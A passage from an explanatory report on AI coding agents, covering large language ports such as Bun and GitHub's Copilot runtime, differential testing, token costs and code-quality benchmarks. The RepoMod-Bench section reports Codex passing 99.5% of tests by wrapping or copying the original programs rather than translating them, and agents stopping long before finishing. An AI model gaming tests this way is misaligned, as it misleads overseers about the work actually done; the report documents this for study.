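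The agents added about 796,000 lines of code on the first day, but when they finished translating, none of it worked. Most of the remaining time went on repairs. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, describes several repair efforts running in parallel once the whole program could be built, including one for unreliable tests and one for differences from the original.

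Those repairs depended on Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run against either version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million individual checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, and nobody skipped or deleted a test to make it pass.

The work used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices, these would cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig, though Willison notes that Anthropic's staff do not pay for their tokens. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. His token figure excludes his own time and the repairs after the merge.

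### What Bun's tests missed

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. The count predates the first full release of the Rust version, so it probably rose later.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a check called "assert" is an ordinary function, so the program always runs any code inside it. The Rust version used "debug_assert!", which the compiler removes, along with any code inside it, from the version that users receive. One of these checks contained the code that registered a file with Bun's tool for refreshing web pages during development, so refreshing worked in the developers' own builds but failed in some users' projects.

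Another fault was in Bun's list of long file names, which is meant to grow in blocks of 2,048. An agent set the block size to 64, with a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase supplied the real one, but no later phase did. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The number got past two reviewing agents and more than a million checks, although a text search for "stand-in" would have found it.

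The Rust version introduced those regressions, but it also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test, which built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the program installed on his own computer.

It is less certain how easy the new code will be to maintain. About 4% of it is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not enforce all its usual memory rules. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team makes the code more like ordinary Rust. A literal translation also carries over old faults. The shortened list of file names exposed an indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

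One large advantage of the literal approach is that the team can still read the result. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner when US export controls had made Fable unavailable. A team that needed Fable to maintain its code would have been stuck.

### GitHub: reviewing 6,000 lines at a time

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is GitHub's account of porting the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, from TypeScript to 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub says the rewrite was not affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests.

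GitHub moved its command-line agent from TypeScript to Rust one piece at a time, unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once. An interface called N-API let the new Rust parts work with the remaining TypeScript, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout. The drawback is that each step creates a temporary boundary between the two languages. GitHub announced in late August that the agent now ran on the Rust version.

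GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The tokens cost roughly $120,000, or 15 cents per new line, compared with 16 cents for Bun's port.

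On average, each pull request contained about 6,250 lines of new code. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, one pull request would take almost 16 hours and all 128 would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. GitHub would have needed three or four full-time reviewers to keep pace with the port.

Reviewing a port is easier than reviewing a new feature because the reviewer can compare the new code with the old. Sumner did this for much of Bun. For the rest, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the guide. That amounts to reading a sample, which is likely to catch a repeated mistake but can easily miss an isolated one. If agents had made the same mistake in one file out of every 20, a random sample of 60 files would have included at least one of those files about 95% of the time. A mistake in just one of Bun's 1,448 files, such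 as the stand-in number, would have had a 4% chance of being in that sample.

People could plausibly catch a bad translation rule this way and correct every file it affected, but they would have to rely on tests to find isolated mistakes. Neither port meets the standard of those who want a person to understand and accept every change.

### Comparing the old program with the new

A port has a further safeguard because the old program still runs. A team can run any input through both programs and check the new program's output against the old one's, whereas characterization tests cover only the inputs someone chose in advance.

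In early 2026, the Ladybird web browser project ported part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. According to an account that Willison quotes, the developer used Claude Code and Codex to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. The developer supervised the work closely, deciding what to port and in what order, and guiding the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

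When Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, he ran seven realistic tasks through both versions and treated every change in behaviour as a bug, according to Anthropic's guide to such projects. He twice threw the whole translation away, improved the rules and started again. The port took a weekend. Claude then wrote more tests and ran them on four successive nights, finding small faults that the seven tasks had missed. Anthropic advises teams to try their tests on deliberately broken code before relying on them, because tests that pass broken code are useless.

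A live service is harder to check than a tool that runs on a user's own computer. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a move from Python to Rust for the service through which customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, and Rust would need much less processor time per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. But users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to define "correct" to include them all.

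Anthropic therefore checked the new API against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the verification took months and that the new version cut processor use by 70%.

Engineers have compared old and new versions on live traffic since long before coding agents. The usual procedure is:

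1. The old version receives a request and answers the customer as normal.
2. The new version receives a copy of the request, and its answer goes only into a log.
3. A program compares the two answers and records any difference.
4. An engineer or agent works out the cause and, if the new version is at fault, corrects it.
5. Once differences are rare enough, the team sends a few customers to the new version, and then gradually the rest.

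If a request makes a payment, the new version must not repeat the payment. Some answers will differ between versions for harmless reasons, such as the time of day. A language model rarely produces the same answer twice, so for a service like Anthropic's it would be better to compare what each version sends to the model, or to feed one recorded answer through both versions.

Heavy traffic makes this method powerful. Suppose the team compares N randomly chosen requests and finds no differences. With 95% confidence, the true share of requests that would differ is no higher than p, where:

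(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

Three million matching requests would therefore put the rate of differing answers below about one in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still answer up to 1,000 of them differently. The calculation also covers only the kinds of request that customers sent during the comparison, so it could miss a bank's year-end run.

### Agents without a supervisor or tests

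*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents port whole programs on their own. The researchers work at Modelcode AI, which sells code modernization. They chose 21 open-source projects in eight languages, totaling 1.6 million lines of code. People use each program through a command line or web interface, so the same tests can run on the original and the translation, regardless of language.

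Each agent received the original code, an empty folder, and up to four hours to fill it. It could not see the 11,616 tests, all of which the original projects passed. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with each of those models. The last column of the table averages each project's highest score from the four combinations.

| Lines in the original | Projects | Tests passed, average of four agents | Tests passed, best agent on each project |
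|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 66.9% | 98.3% |
| 50,000 to 211,000 | 12 | 15.3% | 26.7% |

For every medium-sized project, at least one agent passed more than 94% of the tests. Low scores on these projects often came from one small mistake. For example, in a tool that counts lines of code, an off-by-one error in the count made 96% of the tests fail. An agent that could run the tests would probably have noticed and fixed it. But on the large projects, even the best attempts usually failed most tests.

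One reason is that agents stopped long before finishing. Codex wrote 1,059 lines for Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines, and agents typically wrote 10 to 12 commands for a task manager that has at least 52. Time was not the obstacle, since the agents used an average of only 16 to 39 minutes per project.

To prevent an agent from stopping early, Anthropic's guide recommends having a script, rather than the agent, keep the list of files to translate and count a file as done only when its translation exists. An agent working through Bun's 1,448 files could not declare the job complete after ten. It could still write an empty function, so the port also needed reviewers and tests.

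Differences between languages caused other failures. Gitleaks searches code for passwords using text patterns, and Go and Rust support slightly different patterns. On Hugo, three of the four agents passed less than a third of the tests, partly because Rust has no exact equivalent of Go's template system. Li, Ahmed and colleagues describe such mismatches as genuine barriers to translation. On Gitleaks, though, the two agents running Claude passed 91% and 94% of the tests, while the two running GPT-5.2 passed 3% and 6%, so at least one model could overcome the barrier.

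In an early trial on ten projects, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests but actually translated only three of the projects. For five others it wrote a thin wrapper that ran the original program, and for the remaining two it used outside libraries or copied in existing projects. The tests checked only the programs' output, so they could not distinguish a wrapper from a translation. The researchers then banned these shortcuts, and the scores in the table are from after the ban.

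Both models date from late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. The Bun port covered more than twice as many lines as the largest project in the benchmark and passed every test. A stronger model explains some of Bun's success, but its agents also had tests they could see, a list of every file, eleven days, and a supervisor who corrected their instructions. Jin and colleagues found that newer models also did worse on larger projects when rebuilding Python packages, which suggests that the extra support mattered too.

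### What carries over to ordinary maintenance

Most work on existing software is meant to change what a program does, so the old version's behavior cannot serve as the standard for what is correct. In the case of the website that wrongly logged its users out, running the old version would only reproduce the fault. Someone has to decide how long a login should last, and the agent or a person has to write a test for it.

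A team can still use the old version to check everything that the repair should leave alone. If the team sent the same requests to both versions, only the answers to users whose credentials had just been renewed should differ. Any other difference would probably be a regression. The same comparison works for jobs that should change nothing visible, such as tidying code or upgrading a library. The success of the big ports is fairly good evidence that agents can do this kind of maintenance too, but much weaker evidence that they can add features or change business rules.

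The ports also give little direct evidence about old systems. Bun was five years old, and its original author ran the project. Alves and colleagues studied a twenty-year-old system, where the agent carried over only 70% of the rules and database operations.

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" from a Microsoft job advertisement. The post calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines within months, and warns that executives in government and finance would love to believe it. By line count alone, Sumner beat Microsoft's target, at about 1.5 million lines a month. But he knew the program better than anyone and had more than a million checks ready to run. A bank without such knowledge or checks would first have to find out and record what its old system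 does, which could easily take longer than the translation, just as checking took longer than translation for Anthropic's API.

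## What the tokens cost

An ordinary repair costs far less than the $165,000 of tokens used to port Bun, but the bill for any task grows faster than the number of steps. Each call resends the conversation so far, so if the agent reads a long file early on, the user pays for it again with every later call.

### Why long tasks cost so much more

Suppose each call adds k tokens to the conversation. The first prompt contains k tokens, the second 2k and the last nk, so over n calls the harness sends:

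k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2

If each call adds 3,000 tokens, the conversation is 180,000 tokens long after 60 calls, but the harness has sent 5.49 million tokens in total. Over 120 calls, it would send 21.78 million, almost four times as many.

Prompt caching makes this affordable, despite a small surcharge for storing each new token. In the 60-call task, the provider stores 180,000 tokens and rereads 5.31 million at a fraction of the normal price. The table uses the list prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It assumes that the model wrote 500 of each call's 3,000 new tokens, and that storing tokens for Fable 5.2 carries Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge. The provider also bills those 500 tokens as output.

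| Model | Input without caching | Input with caching | Output | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10.98 | $0.98 | $0.30 | $1.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $21.96 | $1.96 | $0.60 | $2.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $43.92 | $2.86 | $1.20 | $4.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $43.92 | $3.92 | $1.20 | $5.12 |

These totals leave out the harness's own instructions, longer reasoning, sub-agents, web searches and the computers that run the tests. They also assume the programmer never pauses for longer than the cache lasts, which is five minutes for Anthropic's standard cache. After a longer break before the last call, Opus 5.5 would have to process 177,000 old tokens again, which would cost 89 cents instead of 4. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which this conversation would pass at call 91.

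Caching lowers the price of a long task, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. With Opus 5.5, 120 calls in one session would cost $7.28, while two sessions of 60 calls would cost $5.12 in total. Splitting a task saves money if the agent does not have to relearn much in the second session. Tasks in old systems are more likely to be long, because agents may have to explore a lot before they can change anything and messy code can add steps.

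### Why the bill is hard to predict

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues measured how much the cost of a task varies. Each of eight models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2, attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times, using the same harness. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

When a model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

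Runs that cost more were not much more accurate. When the researchers ranked each model's four runs at a task by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This doesn't prove that a larger budget is useless, because an agent that is already stuck will keep spending, but it does suggest that a spending cap would stop many runs that were going to fail anyway. On the tasks that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens than on the tasks that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

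The models could not reliably predict how many tokens they would use. Bai and colleagues had each one inspect the code and give an estimate before starting. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, so even the best estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Every model guessed too low. Sonnet 4.5's estimate also cost about a third as much as the task itself.

A manager can budget for a hundred tasks much more reliably than for one. If the standard deviation of a task's cost is as large as the average cost, the average over 100 independent tasks has a standard error of 10% of that cost. The manager still needs recent data from the team's own codebase, since the tasks studied here all come from well-known Python projects and the models are no longer current.

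A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task. When Sepidband and colleagues tested unmodified Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 averaged 3.7 million tokens per task and Sonnet 5 averaged 1.15 million. At current list prices, using Sonnet 5.5's prices for Sonnet 5, Haiku cost 53 cents per task and Sonnet 36 cents. Haiku also solved fewer tasks, so its cost per solved task was $1.23, compared with 68 cents for Sonnet.

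Much of the money goes on checking. With Haiku on SWE-bench Pro, about two thirds of the tokens came after the agent's first substantial edit, as it reread code, inspected its changes and ran tests. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) report a similar pattern in *Tokenomics*, with code review taking an average of 59.4% of tokens and initial coding only 8.6%. They studied ChatDev, an older system in which several agents act as the staff of a software company. Running on GPT-5, it built 30 small programs from scratch, such as a chess game. Its programmer and reviewer agents pass the code back and forth in conversation, which inflates review's share. The figure is therefore weak evidence about a single agent repairing a large codebase.

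### Fewer tokens can mean a bigger bill

Shortening what the agent reads may not save money. Several tools compress search and test output before the model sees it, and their makers often advertise the share of tokens removed. But according to one widely repeated result, removing 38.4% of tool output raised the bill by 6.8%.

The result comes from Weinberger and Hozez's *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026). They work at PointFive, which sells software for reducing cloud costs. They ran Claude Code 2,908 times on 103 mostly small tasks, with and without three add-ons, and compared the actual charges. The add-on that removed 38.4% of the output was an experimental compressor called RTK-ML. The 95% confidence interval for its extra cost is 2.8% to 11.3%.

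The compressor removed 38.4% of tool output, but tool output made up only about 3.3% of the bill, so this could save at most 1.3%. The agent also took 5% more turns, apparently because it sometimes had to search again for what the compressor had removed. Another add-on, Headroom, raised the bill by 48.4%.

However, the 38.4% figure is a total across all the runs, and in 87 of the 100 tasks that the researchers examined with Haiku 4.5, the compressor removed almost nothing. The sessions were also short, at about 4.5 turns, so the harness's fixed instructions accounted for three quarters of the cost. Tool output would matter much more in a 60-call session. Yet in a separate trial with long sessions, an earlier version of the compressor raised costs by 6.5%, though the trial covered only three tasks.

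Compression can also make an agent's edits fail. In one test, the agent had to quote exactly the code it wanted to replace. Its edits could be applied in 27 of 40 cases with the full text but only 15 with compressed text, because the compressor had altered some of the lines the agent needed to quote.

Sepidband and colleagues' method, FlowPlan, saves tokens by giving the agent a clear stopping point. Before editing a function, the agent looks at a map of the paths the program can take through it and states how the repair should change that map. After the edit, a tool redraws the map and compares it with the plan. If they match, the agent can finish without another round of rereading and testing. In the Ansible repair, this cut calls from 50 to 17 and tokens by four fifths.

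Across three benchmarks and two models, FlowPlan used between 32% and 94% of the usual tokens, with no significant change in the success rate. The cost savings are smaller because most of the tokens it avoids are cheap cached ones. On SWE-bench Pro with Haiku, one version cut tokens by 53%, but at list prices it would have cut the bill by about 35%.

AgentDiet, a rival method in the same tests, has a second model rewrite the conversation in a shorter form. On SWE-bench Verified it cut Haiku's tokens by 21%, but the rewriting adds expensive output tokens. If the second model were priced the same as Haiku, the cost per task would rise from 46 to 86 cents. Teams comparing such tools should ask for the change in dollars per solved task.

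For a team that works on one codebase for years, it may be more promising to keep agents from repeating the same discoveries. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some token costs recur on every task because of the environment the agents work in. Their controller uses experience from earlier tasks and cut average token costs by 18.4 to 30.9% in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot, with similar success rates.

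### What companies get for the money

Benchmarks count solved tasks, but companies need to know whether heavier AI use produces more finished work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks in summer 2026. It compared each engineer's token use with their number of commits (saved sets of changes) each week.

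In weeks when an engineer used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits (95% confidence interval: 2% to 25%). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) spent at least 39 times as much as light users (at the 10th).

A lot of useful work doesn't show up in commits. In 89% of the evaluations in a survey at the same company, technical staff had used their agent for something other than coding, including research, planning and data analysis. The engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the study can't show what would happen if a manager raised or cut their budgets. The study is still good evidence against judging engineers by their token use, as some companies have done. Agarwal and colleagues note that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets and that Amazon shut down a leaderboard of token use.

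They also collect figures from other companies. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said that the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet". Another company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. They did, but AI spending rose at least twentyfold, and the AI cost of each merged pull request rose nearly tenfold. An increase from $5 to $50, for example, could still be worthwhile, because $50 is less than most companies pay for an hour of an engineer's time.

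### The cost of an accepted change

To compare an agent with an engineer, a company has to count the failed attempts and the time people spend reviewing them. If each attempt costs a in tokens and r in review, and a share p of attempts is good enough to accept, then:

cost per accepted change = (a + r) / p

The next table assumes that an engineer costs $100 an hour including overheads, or about $200,000 a year, and that the change would take the engineer three hours to write and a colleague half an hour to review. Each agent attempt is the 60-call session with Opus 5.5, which costs $2.56.

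| How the team makes the change | Tokens | People's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes it | $0 | $350 | $350 |
| An agent succeeds half the time, and tests stop the failures before review | $5 | $50 | $55 |
| An agent succeeds half the time, and a person reviews every attempt | $5 | $100 | $105 |
| An agent succeeds one time in ten, and a person reviews every attempt | $26 | $500 | $526 |

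The agent is cheaper as long as people accept more than about 15% of its attempts. Tokens are a small part of the total in every case. Real reviews may cost more than the table assumes. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of recent research, cites a Google estimate that the author of a change spends about an hour of active work getting it through review. At $100 an hour, that hour alone would cost 39 times as much as the agent's session.

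The table also leaves out mistakes that get past review. If the agent caused one extra $20,000 failure in every 50 changes, that would add $400 to the cost of each change and cancel the saving. On risky code, this added cost could easily decide whether the agent is worth using, but companies rarely publish the failure rates needed to calculate it.

Bhati also reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. This is a prediction about growing use and usage-based pricing, and nobody has measured costs that high across the industry. But a heavy user could reach them. At $2.56 each, the 40 pull requests a day that Kun Chen ships would cost about $26,000 over a working year. If each one took 240 calls to Fable 5.2 instead, the bill would be about $292,000, well above the engineer's $200,000. An average developer would have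 to work in much the same way for Gartner's forecast to come true.

### Whether falling prices remove the limit

Prices have fallen quickly. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's top model in August 2025, the 60-call session would cost $13.59, over five times as much as with Opus 5.5. Costs have fallen most for long sessions, because Anthropic has cut the rate for rereading cached tokens from a tenth of the normal input price to a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2.

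Companies have responded by using more tokens. At JetBrains, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model. One analytics vendor that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that merged work per dollar of AI spending fell by about 70% during 2026. Analytics vendors have an interest in such findings because they sell tools for tracking this spending, but Uber's experience is consistent with the vendor's result.

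Token cost is therefore rarely a good reason not to use an agent for a single repair, even in a large old system. But it limits how many agents a company can run at once, and how long it can leave them working on a problem they may never solve. A spending cap on each task is a fairly good way to limit these long runs. A cap on each engineer is less well targeted, because it mostly affects the heaviest users, whose spending at JetBrains was the most closely tied to their output.

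Cheaper tokens will do little to reduce the cost of people's time. If tokens were free, the $55 change would still cost $50 in people's time. Delegating the whole change to agents would remove most of that $50, but on risky code a company would save money only if the agents' own checks caught nearly all the expensive failures.

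## How technical debt affects agents, and how much they add

Agents may work less well in messy code, and they may also leave code messier than they found it, which can make later changes harder. In the best experiment so far, messy code made agents work a little harder but did not make them fail more often. The larger problem is what agents leave behind, especially earlier features that no longer work.

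### The same program, clean and messy

Messy projects differ from tidy ones in many other ways, such as age and purpose, so comparing agents across projects reveals little about the effect of messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, avoided this problem by preparing two versions of each of six programs. The two versions behave the same way and share an architecture and outside libraries, but one has far more of the problems that SonarQube, a code-quality checker, detects. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

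For each program, agents made a messy version from a clean one, or the reverse. In three private SonarSource programs, they made clean code worse by merging small functions into larger ones, copying logic and adding code that never runs. The process discarded any round of changes that broke the tests. In three public programs, the agents started from the messy version and worked through SonarQube's list of problems, deleting dead code and breaking up some very long functions. The programs range from about 26,000 to 137,000 lines, mostly of Java or Python. In the largest, the messy version has 2,825 problems and the clean one has 94.

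Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total. The task descriptions named no files, so the agent had to find the right code itself. Twenty-seven tasks led it through the parts where the two versions differed most, and the other six were simple controls in parts that were identical. The same hidden tests could check both versions because they tested only each program's external behavior.

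The agent passed an average of 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. In clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

Clean code cut input tokens by 10.7% on tasks that spanned several modules, but raised them by 1.8% on tasks that centred on one complicated function or class, because cleaning had spread the logic over more places the agent had to open. Cleaning helped most when it gave the agent descriptive names to search for. In BCEL, a Java library for working with compiled code, it replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short, clearly named ones, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens on one task.

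The token saving is uncertain, because repeated runs of the same task varied widely. The clean version used fewer input tokens on only 16 of the 27 main tasks. If cleanliness made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 44% of the time. The fall in rereading is better supported, since it appeared in all six programs.

Even if the 8% saving is real, it comes to only about 20 cents on the 60-call session that costs $2.56 with Opus 5.5. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent an eight-hour day cleaning up the code, the team would need about 4,000 such sessions to recover that $800 through lower token costs. Saving tokens is therefore a weak reason to clean up code, though a team might have other good reasons to do it.

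Both versions of each program share an architecture, so the experiment does not test the kind of debt that concerns Eini most, where the parts of an old system have come to depend on one another. An agent might find such dependencies much harder to work around than long functions and unused variables.

### Long files and the cost of review

Agents may also use more tokens to review messy code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 open-source projects. Four agents reviewed each one for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth fixed what they found. The researchers compared the tokens used with the CodeHealth of the changed files, a score from 1 (worst) to 10. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

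All three models in the study (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) used fewer tokens on healthier code. Each extra point of CodeHealth went with a fall of 3.5 to 6.1%, depending on the model. The typical pull request scored 2.8 in the least healthy group and 9.7 in the healthiest. Over that gap of 6.9 points, the difference in tokens comes to between 22% and 35%:

1 − 0.965^6.9 = 0.22 and 1 − 0.939^6.9 = 0.35

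These correlations come from comparing different pieces of code, and they disappeared when the researchers controlled for file size. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues think unhealthy files use more tokens because they are long. If so, splitting a long file could save tokens, while tidying it without shortening it might save none. A line count might also predict how many tokens a review uses about as well as CodeHealth.

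### Building on an agent's own changes

Most benchmarks start every task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to work on code it changed earlier. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's earlier changes make later ones harder. It contains 100 series of three real changes each, taken from 50 Python projects.

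An agent attempted the second and third changes in each series twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from its own. Both attempts used the same instructions, model and hidden tests. The researchers ran five systems, including Claude Code, with the models GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because on the first change in each series, where both attempts started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

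The table divides the pairs by whether the agent's earlier code still passed the tests for the earlier changes. An attempt counts as a success if it passes the new tests and all the earlier ones.

| The agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
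| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When the agent's earlier code passed every test, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This held after Pan and colleagues removed the tasks that earlier changes had already solved. The agent's code was then 2.7 points ahead (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

The 1.9% is so low partly because the researchers' definition of success counted earlier failures that the agents could not see and had not been asked to fix. But even when only the new task counted, agents that started from failing code succeeded 7.6 points less often. In one project, an agent added a function that reads a list of file changes from text. It split the text in a way that lost the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. On the next task, the same agent found its faulty method in the code and used it again in a second function.

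Code that passes all its tests can still cause failures later. When Pan and colleagues asked an agent to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, it fixed only the function that the task used, while the original developer had applied a fix to the whole file. Both versions passed their tests. Code that the developers added later relied on the wider fix, so 8 of the 10 tests for an unrelated task failed in the agent's version. This is technical debt in the usual sense, but across the benchmark such cases were no more common than cases where the agent's earlier code helped.

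SWE-Maintain is an easy test of how agents handle untidy code because its projects are small. The median project has 1,744 lines, or about 17,000 tokens at 10 tokens a line, which is less than 2% of a one-million-token window. An agent can read the whole project before every change, so bad structure hides very little from it. But the benchmark also carries every failed change forward, which makes it harder. In 28% of the cases where earlier tests failed, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task. Most teams would have noticed that and tried again before starting the next task.

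### How small failure rates add up

Rare errors add up over a long series of changes, just as they do over the modules of a large package. If each change preserves earlier behaviour with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that 50 changes all do so is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

The agent would therefore have a 64% chance of breaking something at least once, and the odds would be about even after 34 changes. Vercel reports more than 400 changes a week in its largest repository, where a 2% failure rate would cause at least eight breakages a week.

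The agents in SWE-Maintain did much worse than 98%. Starting from the developers' code, Claude Code with GPT-5.6-Luna solved 55.0% of later tasks but only 41.0% without failing an earlier test, so about a quarter of its successful changes broke something. It could not run the earlier tests, whereas an agent in a well-tested project can. If those tests catch nine out of ten breakages and the agent repairs them before anyone merges the change, a 2% failure rate falls to 0.2%, and the chance of merging 50 changes without a breakage rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

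Real failures are not independent, because an agent can repeat its own mistake, as with the lost line endings, and changes to isolated code are safer than changes to code that everything else uses. If failures cluster in this way, more series of changes will have no failures than if failures were independent, but the series that do go wrong will have more of them.

### How untidy agents' code becomes

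Agents also leave code that works but is badly organised. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each wrote 36 Python programs from scratch and extended them through three to eight stages, without knowing what later stages would require. No model passed every test for a whole program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages.

The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

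weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the weight of all functions with more than ten paths, divided by the total weight. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 120 together, so erosion is 200/320, or 63%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of highly complicated functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The model had repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one function to handle them all.

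Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 human-maintained open-source Python projects. Duplicated or needlessly wordy code made up 44% of the lines in the agents' programs and 19% in the human projects. The comparison is rough because the agents were adding large features to small new programs, while many of the human projects were mature. Erosion also increased over time in 53% of the human projects.

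When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the average erosion in its code fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With most models, such prompts made the code tidier at the start but didn't slow its decline.

Much of the untidiness is duplicated code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on RepoReuse, their benchmark in which agents complete series of five tasks in mature Python libraries. The share of series in which an agent had reimplemented an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

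Despite that rise, the agents seem to have added duplicates at a fairly steady rate. Ma and colleagues count a series from its first duplicate onwards, so the figure cannot fall, and it would rise even if the agents became no more careless. With a constant 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate on each task, it would reach 1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%, after five tasks.

The agents duplicated their own code even though they had seen it. They read at least 98.9% of the earlier functions they should have reused, but called only 67 to 86% of them. In another test, with Qwen3.7-plus, giving the model a short list of the functions it had already written, with advice to reuse them, raised the share it called from 30% to 68%. Giving it the full source code of those functions without the advice made no difference. A team could try the same remedy by listing its most important shared functions in an instruction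 file.

### What happens in real projects

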